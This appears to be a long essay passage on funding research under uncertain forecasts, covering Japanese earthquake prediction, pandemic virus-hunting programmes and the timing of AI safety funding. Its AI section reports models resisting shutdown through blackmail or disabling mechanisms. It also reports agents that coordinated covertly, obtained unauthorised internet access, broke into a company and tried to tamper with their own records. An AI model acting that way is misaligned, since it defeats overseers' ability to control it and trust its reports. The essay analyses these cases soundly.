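Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that even the Parkfield forecast was too vague. They say an earthquake that came by chance had a reasonable probability of fitting the general description, so a success would have been weaker evidence for the model than it looked. They also object that official hazard calculations still use versions of the model, which now have more adjustable parameters and are harder to refute. Forecasters can respond to a failure by making the next forecast harder to disprove without making it more accurate.

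### Geller's criticism and the replies

Robert Geller, an American seismologist at the University of Tokyo, has criticised earthquake prediction since the 1990s. He argued at first that prediction is impossible in principle, because chance governs when an earthquake starts and how large it grows. A group led by Max Wyss of the University of Alaska replied that precursors undoubtedly exist. The dispute faded without being resolved. But Geller does not need to prove impossibility to win the argument about funding, because nobody has shown a method that works repeatedly.

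After the 2011 disaster, Geller's *Shake-up time for Japanese seismology* (2011) called on Japan to scrap the Tokai prediction system and to stop using flawed methods for long-term forecasts. He said that government scientists had become fixated on the southern coast and that this skewed their view of the risk in the northeast (AFP, *Japan's seismologists blinded to March 11 quake*, 2011). In his view, all of Japan is at risk and seismologists cannot reliably say which parts are safer. He has also warned that people may relax in places with a low official risk (Japan Up Close, 2019). In slides for a talk in Tokyo, he wrote that the government had "de facto given up on prediction" but was still obscuring the fact.

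China's experience offers some support for the worry about complacency. According to a history of the Chinese programme cited in *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards*, prediction drew resources away from protection for decades. Chinese leaders had seen prediction as faster and cheaper than improving buildings. In Shizuoka, by contrast, the Tokai warning led to better buildings. An undated warning can evidently encourage protection or displace it, depending on whether officials expect another warning before the disaster.

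Some seismologists accept that the Japanese programme failed but blame its methods. Uyeda (2013), in *On Earthquake Prediction in Japan*, attributes the failure to not capturing precursors. In *Proposal for Earthquake Prediction Program I*, Uyeda, Hayakawa and colleagues complain that the programme put too much emphasis on seismology. They want research on short-term prediction to continue. They could be right about the instruments, but Parkfield had water wells, strain meters and magnetic and electric sensors as well as seismometers, and none of them gave a warning before the 2004 earthquake.

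The long-term forecasts have better defenders. Yoshimitsu Okada, who headed a national research institute for disaster prevention, calculated that 80% of major earthquakes over 29 years had struck inside the areas chosen for closer monitoring. But this figure means little without an estimate of the share that would have struck there by chance. Matsumura thinks it hasty to judge a map of 30-year probabilities on its first few years, and regards the two undersea earthquakes as successes. But the 2011 earthquake also broke an undersea plate boundary, so even the part of the map he trusted most had a serious gap.

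The strongest reply is that the instruments, like the ozone record at Halley, are useful whether or not the forecast proves right. After the Kobe earthquake, Japan built a network that included about 1,400 GPS stations and 1,000 sensitive seismometers, and it made the data free to everyone. Seismometers also make early warning possible by detecting an earthquake that has already begun. The first waves travel at roughly 6 km a second and the more damaging ones at about 3.5 km a second, so a place 100 km away can get up to 12 seconds' notice, enough to stop machinery or get under a table. This is a good argument for paying for the instruments openly as monitoring, but it does not justify a committee whose task was to announce an earthquake in advance.

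### The 2025 revision for the Nankai Trough

The Tokai zone is the northeastern end of the Nankai Trough, a plate boundary off Japan's southern coast that has produced a great earthquake every 90 to 150 years. In 2013 the government's Earthquake Research Committee put the chance of another within 30 years at 60–70%, according to Xinhua's *Japan govt panel raises Nankai Trough megaquake probability to 80%* (2025). The committee recalculates the figure every January to account for the time that has passed, and by January 2025 it had risen to about 80%.

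In September 2025 the committee replaced this figure with a range of 60% to 94.5% or higher. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) gives two reasons: some old measurements of how far the ground had risen at Muroto, a port on the south coast, were unreliable, and strain does not build up at a constant rate. The calculation uses the time-predictable model, which depends on how far the land rose in past earthquakes. Asia Business Daily's *Should We Cancel Trips to Japan?* reports that the measurements come from ambiguous historical documents and that construction work may have altered the ground.

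The committee also published a second range, 20–50%, using its method for undersea earthquakes in other regions. This method considers only the intervals between past earthquakes. The committee said it was hard to choose between the two. The time-predictable model failed at Parkfield, which is a reason to give the lower range considerable weight, although a model that fails for magnitude 6 earthquakes on one fault could still work for much larger ones on another.

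Officials said the revision did not mean the danger had increased and urged people to keep preparing. Both ranges fall in the highest of the government's three risk categories, according to Science Japan's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025). The committee's head, Naoshi Hirata, said the earthquake might be more than 30 years away or might come within a year. Tokyo Weekender reported that the mayor of Shizuoka city called the two ranges extremely confusing.

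For most preparations, the officials have a good case. If strengthening a building costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent in an earthquake, it is worth doing when the chance of the earthquake is above 10%, and all the estimates, from 20% to 94.5%, are above that. Research to decide between the two methods would not change that choice. It could affect how the government divides money between regions, because other parts of Japan may have as strong a claim to funding if the risk of a Nankai earthquake is 20%, but not if it is 90%.

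The wide ranges describe the evidence better than the single figure of 80% did, but they are harder to test. Thirty years without the earthquake would favour a probability of 20% over one of 94.5% by more than 14 to 1, but would favour 50% over 60% by only 1.25 to 1. The committee could defend either of those last two figures today.

### Stopping rules and why nobody applied one

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which a funder ends or cuts a programme. The date of the Tokai earthquake could not provide one, but the 1978 law also relied on the claim that large earthquakes have recognisable precursors, which scientists could test elsewhere. A method that recognised precursors before half of all magnitude 7 earthquakes would have only a one-in-1,000 chance of missing ten in a row. Japan has about one such earthquake a year, but many strike offshore, where instruments were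 sparse. The test might therefore have taken twenty or thirty years, which is still much less time than the system lasted.

| Date | A rule officials could have set | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1978, Tokai law | End the warning system if ten well-monitored large earthquakes pass without a precursor that anyone recognised in advance | Set no test and no expiry date |
| 1993, Parkfield | Continue only while the expected cost of waiting is less than a full recording is worth | Reviewed the experiment and continued it |
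| 1995, Kobe | Suspend the Tokai system until outside reviewers accept a method of prediction | Kept the Tokai committee |
| 2004, Parkfield | Stop paying for short-term prediction there if the instruments record no precursor | Had set no such rule, though Bakun and colleagues advised a change of direction |
| 2011, northeast coast | Suspend the Tokai system if the new national network gave no warning of a magnitude 9 earthquake | Kept the system for six more years |

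Parkfield came closest to having a rule, because the end of the forecast window prompted a review. The reviewers had a sound reason to continue the experiment, since one of its original aims was to record an earthquake at close range and Parkfield was still the best place in the country to do it. They also found serious faults in how USGS had run it. USGS had made little provision for outside review, some researchers were slow to release their data, and some project chiefs had stayed for as little as a year.

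The Tokai system had lost its main justification by 1995, but several things probably kept it going. Ending it would have meant changing a law. Earthquakes elsewhere did not contradict the warning about Suruga Bay, so supporters could always say that the system had not yet been properly tested. Officials risked very little by keeping it open, but could have been blamed if they closed it and the earthquake came the following year. The instruments also had other uses, so abolishing the system would have saved the government less than the system's full budget.

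This last point makes a stopping rule easier to accept. A funder can stop funding short-term prediction and keep paying for the seismometers, a less drastic decision if the two have separate budgets from the start. Japan did roughly this in 2017, when it gave up on announcing the Tokai earthquake in advance but continued to monitor the fault.

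## Pandemic research and the dispute over searching for new viruses

Before 2020, almost all infectious disease researchers expected another pandemic, but nobody could predict the virus, the date or the death toll. In 2005 David Nabarro, a United Nations official responsible for pandemic influenza, said that an influenza pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. On 6 November 2019, weeks before the first reports of COVID-19, *A new twenty-first century science for effective epidemic response* (Bedford, Farrar and colleagues, 2019) warned that epidemics would become more frequent and harder to contain.

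The forecast was right, but funders could not tell from it which research to pay for. They could send researchers to look for dangerous viruses in animals before those viruses reached people. Or they could prepare for whatever appeared, by monitoring people for unfamiliar infections and designing vaccines that could be adapted to a whole family of viruses. Searching in animals also requires forecasting which animal viruses are likely to cause a pandemic, and scientists disagree about whether that is possible.

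### PREDICT and the Global Virome Project

Viruses that pass from animals to people cause many new diseases. *What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure development?* (Aatresh and Lipsitch, 2025) cites an estimate that about 60% of emerging disease events begin with a pathogen crossing from animals, and that about 70% of those pathogens come from wildlife. Supporters of searching for new viruses hope to identify them early, keep people away from the animals that carry them, and start work on vaccines.

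The largest attempt was PREDICT, which the American foreign-aid agency USAID and the University of California, Davis, ran from 2009 to 2020 with partners in over 30 countries. According to Makowski's *Zoonotic Disease Research Program Shut Down*, USAID launched it after an outbreak of H5N1 bird flu. PREDICT also trained local staff to monitor known viruses. Its teams collected more than 500,000 samples, mostly from over 70,000 animals, and detected more than 800 new viruses, some of them strains of known species. Only one of the new species is known to cause disease in people, and the researchers found it while helping to investigate a human outbreak.

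*Building a global atlas of zoonotic viruses* (Carroll, Watson and colleagues, 2018) presented a much larger plan, the Global Virome Project, which would catalogue most of the world's animal viruses that might infect people, at a cost of $1.2bn over ten years. Carroll worked at USAID and one of his co-authors at Davis, so the institutions behind PREDICT were also promoting its successor.

### The argument for surveillance

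In *Pandemics*, a comment in *Nature*, Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen (2018) urged governments to spend on surveillance instead of prediction. A virus causes an epidemic only if its genes, its animal hosts and human behaviour combine in the right way, and scientists know too little about these interactions to say which virus will cause the next one. RT Magazine's *Predicting the next pandemic* summarises a later essay with a similar argument. It says that scientists have probably identified less than 0.001% of all viruses, and that their data are biased towards viruses found in people and farm animals. Viruses also evolve so quickly that a survey would soon be out of date.

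The number of unknown animal viruses that could infect people is also uncertain. Aatresh and Lipsitch cite one estimate of 10,000 in wild and domestic mammals and another of over 600,000 in mammals and birds. Suppose one of 10,000 viruses will cause the next pandemic, and a laboratory test recognises it 90% of the time but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The test would produce about 100 false alarms, or about 6,000 if there were 600,000 viruses. Nobody could develop a vaccine against every virus flagged in the larger group, and no existing test is known to be this accurate.

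Testing sick people narrows the search to viruses that can already infect humans, which excludes most candidates. *Mitigating Future Respiratory Virus Pandemics*, a 2021 review, therefore predicts that testing people who work with animals will be more efficient than studying every virus in many animal species. Early detection also helps against any virus. If infections double every three days, a response that starts two weeks sooner faces about one twenty-fifth as many cases. But surveillance finds an outbreak only after people have caught the virus, and it achieves nothing if officials suppress or ignore the result.

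### Replies from supporters of the search

*Relevance of national, regional and global virome projects on pandemics prediction, prevention*, a 2023 defence of the Global Virome Project, points out that the Human Genome Project cost $2.7bn and that the losses from COVID-19 were far larger. If a pandemic costs the world $10,000bn, the $1.2bn virome project would pay for itself by reducing the chance of one by just 0.012 percentage points. But the same reduction would also justify spending $1.2bn on surveillance or vaccines, so the comparison can't show which to choose.

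According to the same defence, the 2018 advice is outdated because the US National Science Foundation began funding research on pandemic prediction in 2021. That funding shows that the idea had become popular after COVID-19, but it is not evidence that prediction works.

Aatresh and Lipsitch looked for such evidence in the history of vaccines. Of about 250 viruses known to infect people, they found 11 that scientists had discovered in animals before the first human outbreak. Three of these, monkeypox, Zika and Rift Valley fever, later caused notable outbreaks. Scientists had known about Zika since 1947 and Rift Valley fever since 1931, yet neither had a licensed human vaccine in 2025. The World Health Organization declared seven international emergencies over viruses from 2009 to 2022. Only two involved new pathogens, both from families scientists had already studied extensively. Four leading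 health organisations publish lists of the viruses that most need vaccines or drugs, and none of the listed viruses was discovered through this century's systematic searches.

In *The value of virological research in wildlife*, Lowen, Runstadler and Lakdawala (2026) object that licensed vaccines are the wrong measure. Vaccines take many years to develop, and researchers can't test whether one protects people against a virus that isn't circulating. Field research has more immediate uses. Farmers can protect their animals and workers if they know that a dangerous influenza strain is spreading among migratory birds, and health officials can warn villagers about bat colonies that carry Marburg virus.

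Prevented outbreaks are also hard to count, because nobody can be sure that an outbreak would otherwise have happened. Experts in GAO's *Virus Field Research* (2024) cite several preventive measures that drew partly on field research, but GAO found it difficult to establish what those measures achieved. The lack of vaccines is therefore good evidence against one of the benefits supporters promised, but weak evidence against the others.

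The two sides now disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Lowen and colleagues concede that cataloguing wildlife viruses alone probably has little direct benefit for public health. Lipsitch and Aatresh (2026), in *Reply to Lowen et al., “The value of virological research in wildlife”*, welcome the concession but add that funders have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such cataloguing and that supporters have proposed billions more. They judged the searches by vaccines because leading supporters had cited vaccines as a benefit. This leaves little support for a universal catalogue, but a reasonable case for sampling animals where people are likely to be exposed. In *Inside Virus Evolution*, a 2026 interview in European Medical Journal, Holmes himself says he wants sampling at live markets, at abattoirs and near bat roosts.

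### From SARS and MERS to the COVID-19 vaccines

Coronaviruses caused two deadly new diseases before COVID-19: SARS, which spread in 2002 and 2003, and MERS, which doctors first identified in 2012. Both gave vaccine researchers a reason to study the spike, the protein that a coronavirus uses to enter cells. The spike changes shape during entry, and a vaccine works best if it presents the earlier shape to the immune system. In 2017 a team working on MERS reported that altering two amino acids held the spike in that shape.

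After Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, vaccine designers could make the same two changes at the matching points in its spike. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech both used this design, and American regulators authorised their vaccines that December. Aatresh and Lipsitch likewise trace the first coronavirus vaccine to years of work that followed the human outbreaks of SARS and MERS.

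Giving the pandemic forecast a percentage of the credit for the vaccines would be misleading. They also depended on mRNA technology, the virus's genome, obtained from patients, and large sums of public money for trials and factories. If any of these had been missing, the vaccines would have come later, so one could credit each factor with most of the time saved, and the shares would add up to more than 100%.

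A forecast was part of the reason for the coronavirus research. SARS and MERS had killed people, and scientists would have studied them for that reason alone. But SARS had stopped spreading by 2004, and the main reason to continue working on a vaccine was that SARS or a related virus might appear later. That forecast did not include a date or death toll, but it identified the right family of viruses.

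The searches for new viruses in animals deserve less credit. *Evolution of pathogen tolerance and emerging infections*, a 2021 paper, credits programmes such as PREDICT with helping scientists isolate and classify SARS-CoV-2 quickly. However, the vaccine designers worked from the genome of a virus taken from patients.

### Preparing for a family of viruses

Preparing for virus families rather than individual viruses makes the problem much smaller. By one classification, only 26 families contain a virus known to infect people. A vaccine for a single animal virus is useful only if that virus spreads to people, but a vaccine design that works across a family could help against any member, including undiscovered ones. Funders can therefore support this research without agreeing on which virus will cause the next pandemic.

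The approach is harder than the coronavirus example suggests. Regulators have approved a vaccine for at least one virus in 16 of the 26 families, but success with one member does not guarantee success with another. Zika, a flavivirus, still had no vaccine in 2025, although the first flavivirus vaccine dates from 1937. HIV's family has no approved human vaccine, despite decades of intensive work. A future pandemic could also come from a family that researchers had neglected, in which case the coronavirus work would be much less useful.

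Budgets tend to follow the latest outbreak, and according to the 2021 review, support for work on new viruses fades as public interest does. A funder could reduce this problem by paying for basic vaccine research on several virus families over a long period and shifting money only when new evidence changes estimates of their relative risks. Some of that money would be wasted on families that never cause a pandemic, which is unavoidable unless someone can predict which family will matter.

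### DEEP VZN and research that adds to the danger

Earlier sections considered the money and time that research takes and the harm that a misleading result can do. Research on dangerous viruses can also cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Animals known to carry dangerous viruses have bitten field researchers and sometimes infected them. A virus could also escape from a laboratory. The biologist Kevin Esvelt warns that if researchers identify a virus capable of causing a pandemic and publish its genome, people with the right skills could build it.

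These concerns helped end DEEP VZN, PREDICT's successor. USAID launched the $125m programme in October 2021 to look for unknown coronaviruses, filoviruses such as Ebola, and paramyxoviruses such as Nipah. That December, two White House biosecurity officials privately advised the head of USAID to close it, according to BMJ Group, and she later promised a review. Senator James Risch blocked its funding because he thought the risks far outweighed the benefits (Risch, in *Risch on Termination of Virus Hunting Program*). USAID told Senate staff in July 2023 that it was shutting the programme down, and publicly cited "the relative risks and impact of our programming".

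Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* reports that the programme had received only about 10% of its money and had not begun field work. Its closure therefore reflects a judgement about expected risk and is not evidence of what its teams would have found. Researchers cannot use COVID-19 to estimate the risk either, because scientists have not established whether the pandemic began with a research accident or with natural spread from animals.

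The value-of-information arithmetic can include this danger. Let q be the probability that a study causes the catastrophe, and assume that protection would not stop an accident. The study's net value is then

value of the information − cost of the study − q × L.

In the first section's example, the possible loss L was $1,000bn, and a conclusive study that cost $100m was worth $0.99bn when the danger had a 0.1% chance of being real. A q of about one in 1,100 would cancel the entire benefit.

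Higher stakes can lower the limit on q. At a 1% chance of real danger, the information is worth $9.9bn, and the study is worthwhile if q is below about 1%. If the loss were ten times larger, the information would still be worth $9.9bn, because a study can't save more than the cost of protection. But an accident would do ten times as much damage, so q would have to be below 0.1%. People who defend risky research by citing the size of the catastrophe therefore need to show that an accident is correspondingly unlikely.

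Esvelt's objection is harder to answer with better laboratory safety. To help vaccine designers, the search has to identify viruses that could cause a pandemic, and an attacker would want the same information.

### Clancy's break-even calculation

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, asks more broadly whether science as a whole could become so dangerous that a pause would be better. He imagines a time when small groups can engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature, and uses d for the extra probability, per person and per year, of dying in a resulting catastrophe. Pausing all science for one year would delay the start of this period by a year, but people would also lose a year of scientific progress.

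He introduces the model with a parent who cares about a child and a future grandchild, each of whom can expect lifetime welfare U. An extra year of danger gives the child a probability d of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2dU. Science helps the grandchild in two ways. A year of it raises lifetime welfare by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through longer life. The costs and benefits are equal when

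2dU = (0.125% + 0.261%) × U,

which gives d ≈ 0.19%. Clancy's full model adds population growth, a 74-year delay before science benefits the average person, and a 2% chance each year that the world changes too much for past trends to be a guide. He compares its results with forecasts that he derived from a tournament on catastrophic risks. The forecasters included biosecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

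| Estimate | Extra chance of death per person per year |
|---|---|
| Break-even in the main model | About 0.16% |
| Break-even with a more realistic model of health | About 0.13% |
| Biosecurity experts' forecast | 0.0385% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 0.0021% |

The experts' forecast is roughly equivalent to an extra pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 was in 2021 every two and a half years, while the superforecasters' is equivalent to one every 48 years. Even on the experts' forecast, the benefits of science exceed its costs in the main model, and the danger would have to be about four times greater for the two to be equal. The 18-fold difference between the forecasts therefore does not change the decision on this measure.

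Once the model includes human extinction, the result depends on whose forecasts are used. The experts' forecasts imply an extinction risk of 0.0229% a year from engineered viruses, about 140 times the superforecasters' figure. With the more realistic model of health and using the experts' figure, a pause is better if humanity's long-run future is worth more than about 95 years of the world's present welfare. Using the superforecasters' figure, it would have to be worth more than about 19,000 years. Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates. He also notes that a pause would not delay the danger if scientists have already published the discoveries an attacker would need.

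Clancy's calculation doesn't justify DEEP VZN, because it counts the benefits of all science, including work unrelated to viruses. He also says that some fields with unusually prominent risks need separate treatment, such as gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause more severe disease.

His figures suggest a rough test for a single field. If benefits and dangers add up across fields, a field does more harm than good on the experts' forecast when its share of the danger is more than about four times its share of the benefits. On the superforecasters' forecast, the ratio would have to exceed about 75. A field that supplied 0.1% of the benefits and 1% of the danger would therefore do more harm than good on the experts' forecast but not on the superforecasters'. The disagreement between the two forecasts matters far more for a decision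 about one risky programme than for a decision about science as a whole.

### Funding and rules since 2025

American support for both approaches has weakened. USAID, which had paid for PREDICT, stopped operating in July 2025. The following month the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500m, although mRNA is one of the few vaccine technologies that developers can quickly adapt to an unfamiliar virus. Holmes said in the 2026 interview that a global early-detection system was technically feasible, but that geopolitical tensions were obstructing open data sharing.

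In May 2025 President Trump also ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research* reports that such work has improved scientific understanding but that experts disagree about its practical benefits. GAO wants the health department to publish more about how it assesses and reduces the risks.

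Deciding which experiments need special review requires forecasting. A 2017 policy required agencies to refer proposals that were "reasonably anticipated" to create or involve a high-risk pathogen. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* describes GAO's complaint that officials could interpret this phrase inconsistently. GAO asked for a clearer standard, which would help reviewers treat similar proposals alike, but they would still have to predict what an experiment might produce.

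## AI safety research funded without an agreed date for advanced AI

Coronavirus researchers had two deadly outbreaks to study before 2020, but the first people to warn about advanced AI had no dangerous system to examine. Experts disagreed about whether one would exist in ten years, in a hundred years, or ever. Some funders still paid for AI safety research, which is work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend and on detecting when they don't. Without an agreed date, funders have to decide when to pay for this research as well as whether to pay for it.

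### Omohundro's prediction

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems built to pursue a goal would tend to gather resources and protect themselves, even if nobody had programmed them to. His example was a very intelligent chess computer. It would play better with more computing power and could not play if someone switched it off, so it would have reason to seek more computing power and to stop people from switching it off. Omohundro did not say when such systems would exist or how much harm they would do.

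In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) split this prediction into two claims. They judged the weak claim, that an ordinary AI design could develop these drives, "nearly certainly true". Each step toward them makes the machine better at its original goal, so only an unusual or specially designed goal would rule the drives out.

The strong claim, that the drives are very likely to appear, needs further assumptions. Omohundro relied on a theorem that an agent can be exploited if its choices don't maximise expected utility, a consistent measure of how much it values each outcome. He expected AI systems to redesign themselves to avoid such losses. But people constantly break the theorem's rules and lose only small amounts, for example by buying extended warranties. A machine that loses equally little would have only a weak reason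 to change itself, and might avoid doing so if it risked losing something it values. Armstrong and colleagues also called it plausible but unproven that a system with these drives would pursue them even if doing so killed people.

They still advised AI designers to keep the prediction in mind, and compared it to the supply and demand curves of economics, which are useful even though real people don't always behave as the curves predict. The weak claim gives a funder reason to look for the behaviour, but justifying expensive protection would take something closer to the strong claim.

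In 2025, Anthropic and the research group Palisade tested language models in situations where finishing a task conflicted with being replaced or shut down. Some models resorted to blackmail or disabled the shutdown mechanism. The situations were contrived, and clearer instructions removed much of the resistance to shutdown, so the results provide little evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use.

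*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident involving roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident was not staged to elicit this behaviour, which is close to the resource-seeking that Omohundro described. Together with the experiments, it makes the weak claim hard to deny. The strong claim is about how common the behaviour is, which a few striking cases can't establish without a count of the systems that behaved as intended.

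### Open Philanthropy's decision

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that reviewed asteroid detection in 2013, also investigated global catastrophic risks as a group. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) reports that it had no credible estimates of how likely such catastrophes were, though some seemed to have a non-trivial chance of happening. The investigation consisted mainly of conversations with two people. It found a few small organisations working on catastrophic risks in general, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. The two largest, one of which specialised in AI, each spent about $1.1m.

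In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, made AI a priority. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. His argument needed only a minimum probability for a fixed period, not a most likely date.

If transformative AI has not arrived by 2036, the forecast's deadline, that will be only weak evidence about how likely it was. It will favour a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance over one who gave it 50% by only 1.8 to 1.

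Disaster is also much less likely than transformative AI, to which Karnofsky gave a 10% chance. If only one such transition in a hundred would go catastrophically wrong, the probability of disaster would be 0.1%. At that probability, the first section's conclusive study was worth paying for, but its weak study was worth nothing. Safety research in 2016 was surely closer to the weak study. Karnofsky's 10% figure was therefore a good reason to take the subject seriously, but it could not show that any particular project was worth its cost.

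Many of the early grants paid for people and institutions. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6m to a new research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, and later funded doctoral fellowships. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30m over three years in return for a seat on the board. OpenAI has since built some of the world's most capable AI systems, so this grant may have added to the danger, as critics say virus hunting does. The effect was probably modest, because investors later gave the company far more.

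Governments have since begun funding this research too. The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners launched a £15m fund for alignment research in July 2025, and Canada has set aside C$50m over five years for its own institute. Open Philanthropy offered about $40m for technical safety research in one call for proposals in early 2025. That $40m is many times what the whole field spent in 2014, but only a thirtieth of NASA's commitment to NEO Surveyor.

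### Whether to work now or wait

The philosopher Toby Ord examined the timing of such work in a 2014 essay. He granted that there is a reason to wait, because people working long before a danger arrives can't foresee it clearly and may study the wrong problem. But some early work has lasting effects. A field's direction is easier to change before its habits are fixed, and a researcher trained today can train others who will be ready when the danger is close.

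Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford, added a reason to concentrate on early dates. Many more people will work on AI safety before advanced AI arrives if it is decades away, whereas if it comes soon, today's researchers will have done most of the work. If extra work brings diminishing returns, an hour spent on the early scenario is worth more than that scenario's probability alone would suggest.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks most AI safety work should wait until researchers understand the systems better. He expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as earlier technologies did, with people correcting problems as they meet them in real systems. He makes an exception for "foom", a sudden jump in which one system becomes far more capable than the rest of the world, because nobody would then have time to learn from smaller failures, but he considers this unlikely.

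A small example can show which of these claims matter. A funder has $100m and can spend it now or in ten years. Advanced AI arrives within those ten years with probability e, and otherwise later. Research scores 1 per dollar if it is perfectly aimed and few others are doing it. Money spent now scores 0.6 if AI comes early, since the systems will probably resemble today's, and u if it comes late. Money saved for ten years scores nothing if AI comes early. If AI comes late it scores 0.5, because the research will be better aimed but many others will be doing it. The expected scores are

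now: 0.6e + u(1 − e)

later: 0.5(1 − e).

| Chance that AI comes within ten years (e) | Now, if early work ages badly (u = 0.1) | Now, if it ages moderately (u = 0.2) | Now, if it ages well (u = 0.4) | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The funder should wait if e is 10% and spend now if e is 50%, however well early work ages. The break-even value of e is 40% if the work ages badly and 14% if it ages well.

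Ord's argument supports a higher u, and Cotton-Barratt's lowers the value of waiting. If crowding cut the score of later work from 0.5 to 0.3, the break-even point for work that ages moderately would fall from 33% to 14%. Hanson would lower u. He would also object to the score of zero for money saved when AI comes early, because a gradual arrival would give the funder time to spend it. If that money scored 0.4 instead, the break-even point would rise from 33% to 60%. The score of zero is correct if the change is sudden, which Hanson treats as an exception.

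The funder could also find out u, how useful early work remains later. Suppose e is 30% and u is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. Spending now then scores 0.355 on average, and waiting scores 0.35. If the funder could learn u first, it would wait if u were 0.1 and spend now if u were 0.4, for an average score of 0.405. On a budget of $100m, the gain is equivalent to about $14m of extra research. In practice, the funder would learn u by paying for some early work and seeing whether later researchers use it.

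In the example, the funder must spend either everything or nothing. With diminishing returns, the first few million dollars do more good than the last, so a funder near the break-even point would do best to spend part of the money now.

### How far apart the dates are

Published forecasts fall on both sides of these break-even points. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this a reluctant conclusion. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI systems take over AI research during 2027.

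*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports much later dates from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those two points gives a 28% chance by 2036, which is below the break-even point unless early work remains useful.

Some of this gap arises because the survey dates from late 2023, and some because the definitions differ, since Clark's system needs to be good only at AI research. A funder worried about self-improving AI might reasonably care more about Clark's event. But forecasts of the same event differ too. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI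 research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, yet they disagreed about when it would happen, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The interviewers had invited 182 people and found some participants through personal contacts, so the 20 out of 25 may not represent the field.

Armstrong and colleagues had little faith in any forecast of when AI would arrive. Earlier predictions showed no sign of converging, and experts' predictions looked no different from other people's. Armstrong and colleagues found that models did better than personal judgement. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made predictions for 2009 by extending trends in computing. When nine volunteers assessed them, 42% of the verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", which was impressive for such specific claims. Kurzweil himself had counted 102 of 108 as correct.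 Forecasters in 2026 have better trends to extrapolate than those of the 1960s did, but they still have to judge which trend matters and whether it will continue.

### The case for an intelligence explosion

Researchers now seriously study Hanson's exception, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress take months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, argue that better software alone could cause one. AI systems would take over more of the research and produce better systems, which would have the same effect as adding research staff.

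Diminishing returns push the other way, since each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. The paper summarises the balance in a number r, the returns to research effort. In a simple version of the model, doubling the total research done so far makes AI software 2^r times as efficient, and the number of automated researchers grows in proportion to that efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

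2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer and progress gradually slows. If r is 1.2, each takes 11% less time, and if r is 1.9, 28% less. A modest error in estimating r can therefore turn a forecast of slowing progress into one of an explosion.

The best available estimates of r, from three subfields of AI, range from 1.2 to 1.9, with substantial uncertainty. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, then within about 18 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

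Several things could hinder an explosion, though little is known about them, according to the paper. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, but nobody has established whether they do. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and it is unclear how far developers can shorten this. There are no good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate. The supply of text from the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028, although AI systems can generate their own practice material in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers.

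Like the nuclear winter forecast, this one has parts that researchers can test separately, but limited access is an obstacle. AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Estimating r also requires knowing how the companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and automated labour, which only they know. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider mandatory reporting of standard metrics and to pay for independent measurement. Some companies already publish figures voluntarily, but coverage is patchy. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also favoured measures based on transparency, but they were split over regulatory "red lines".

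Funding measurement is sensible in this position because it costs little and would be useful whichever side is right about the dates. A funder could also use the results to choose the right row of the table above. The case for measurement is stronger if an intelligence explosion would be sudden, because governments could not gather the data and draft rules after it had begun. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes the related danger that automated research might speed up AI's capabilities more than it speeds up safety research or society's ability to respond.

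### METR's measurements at Anthropic

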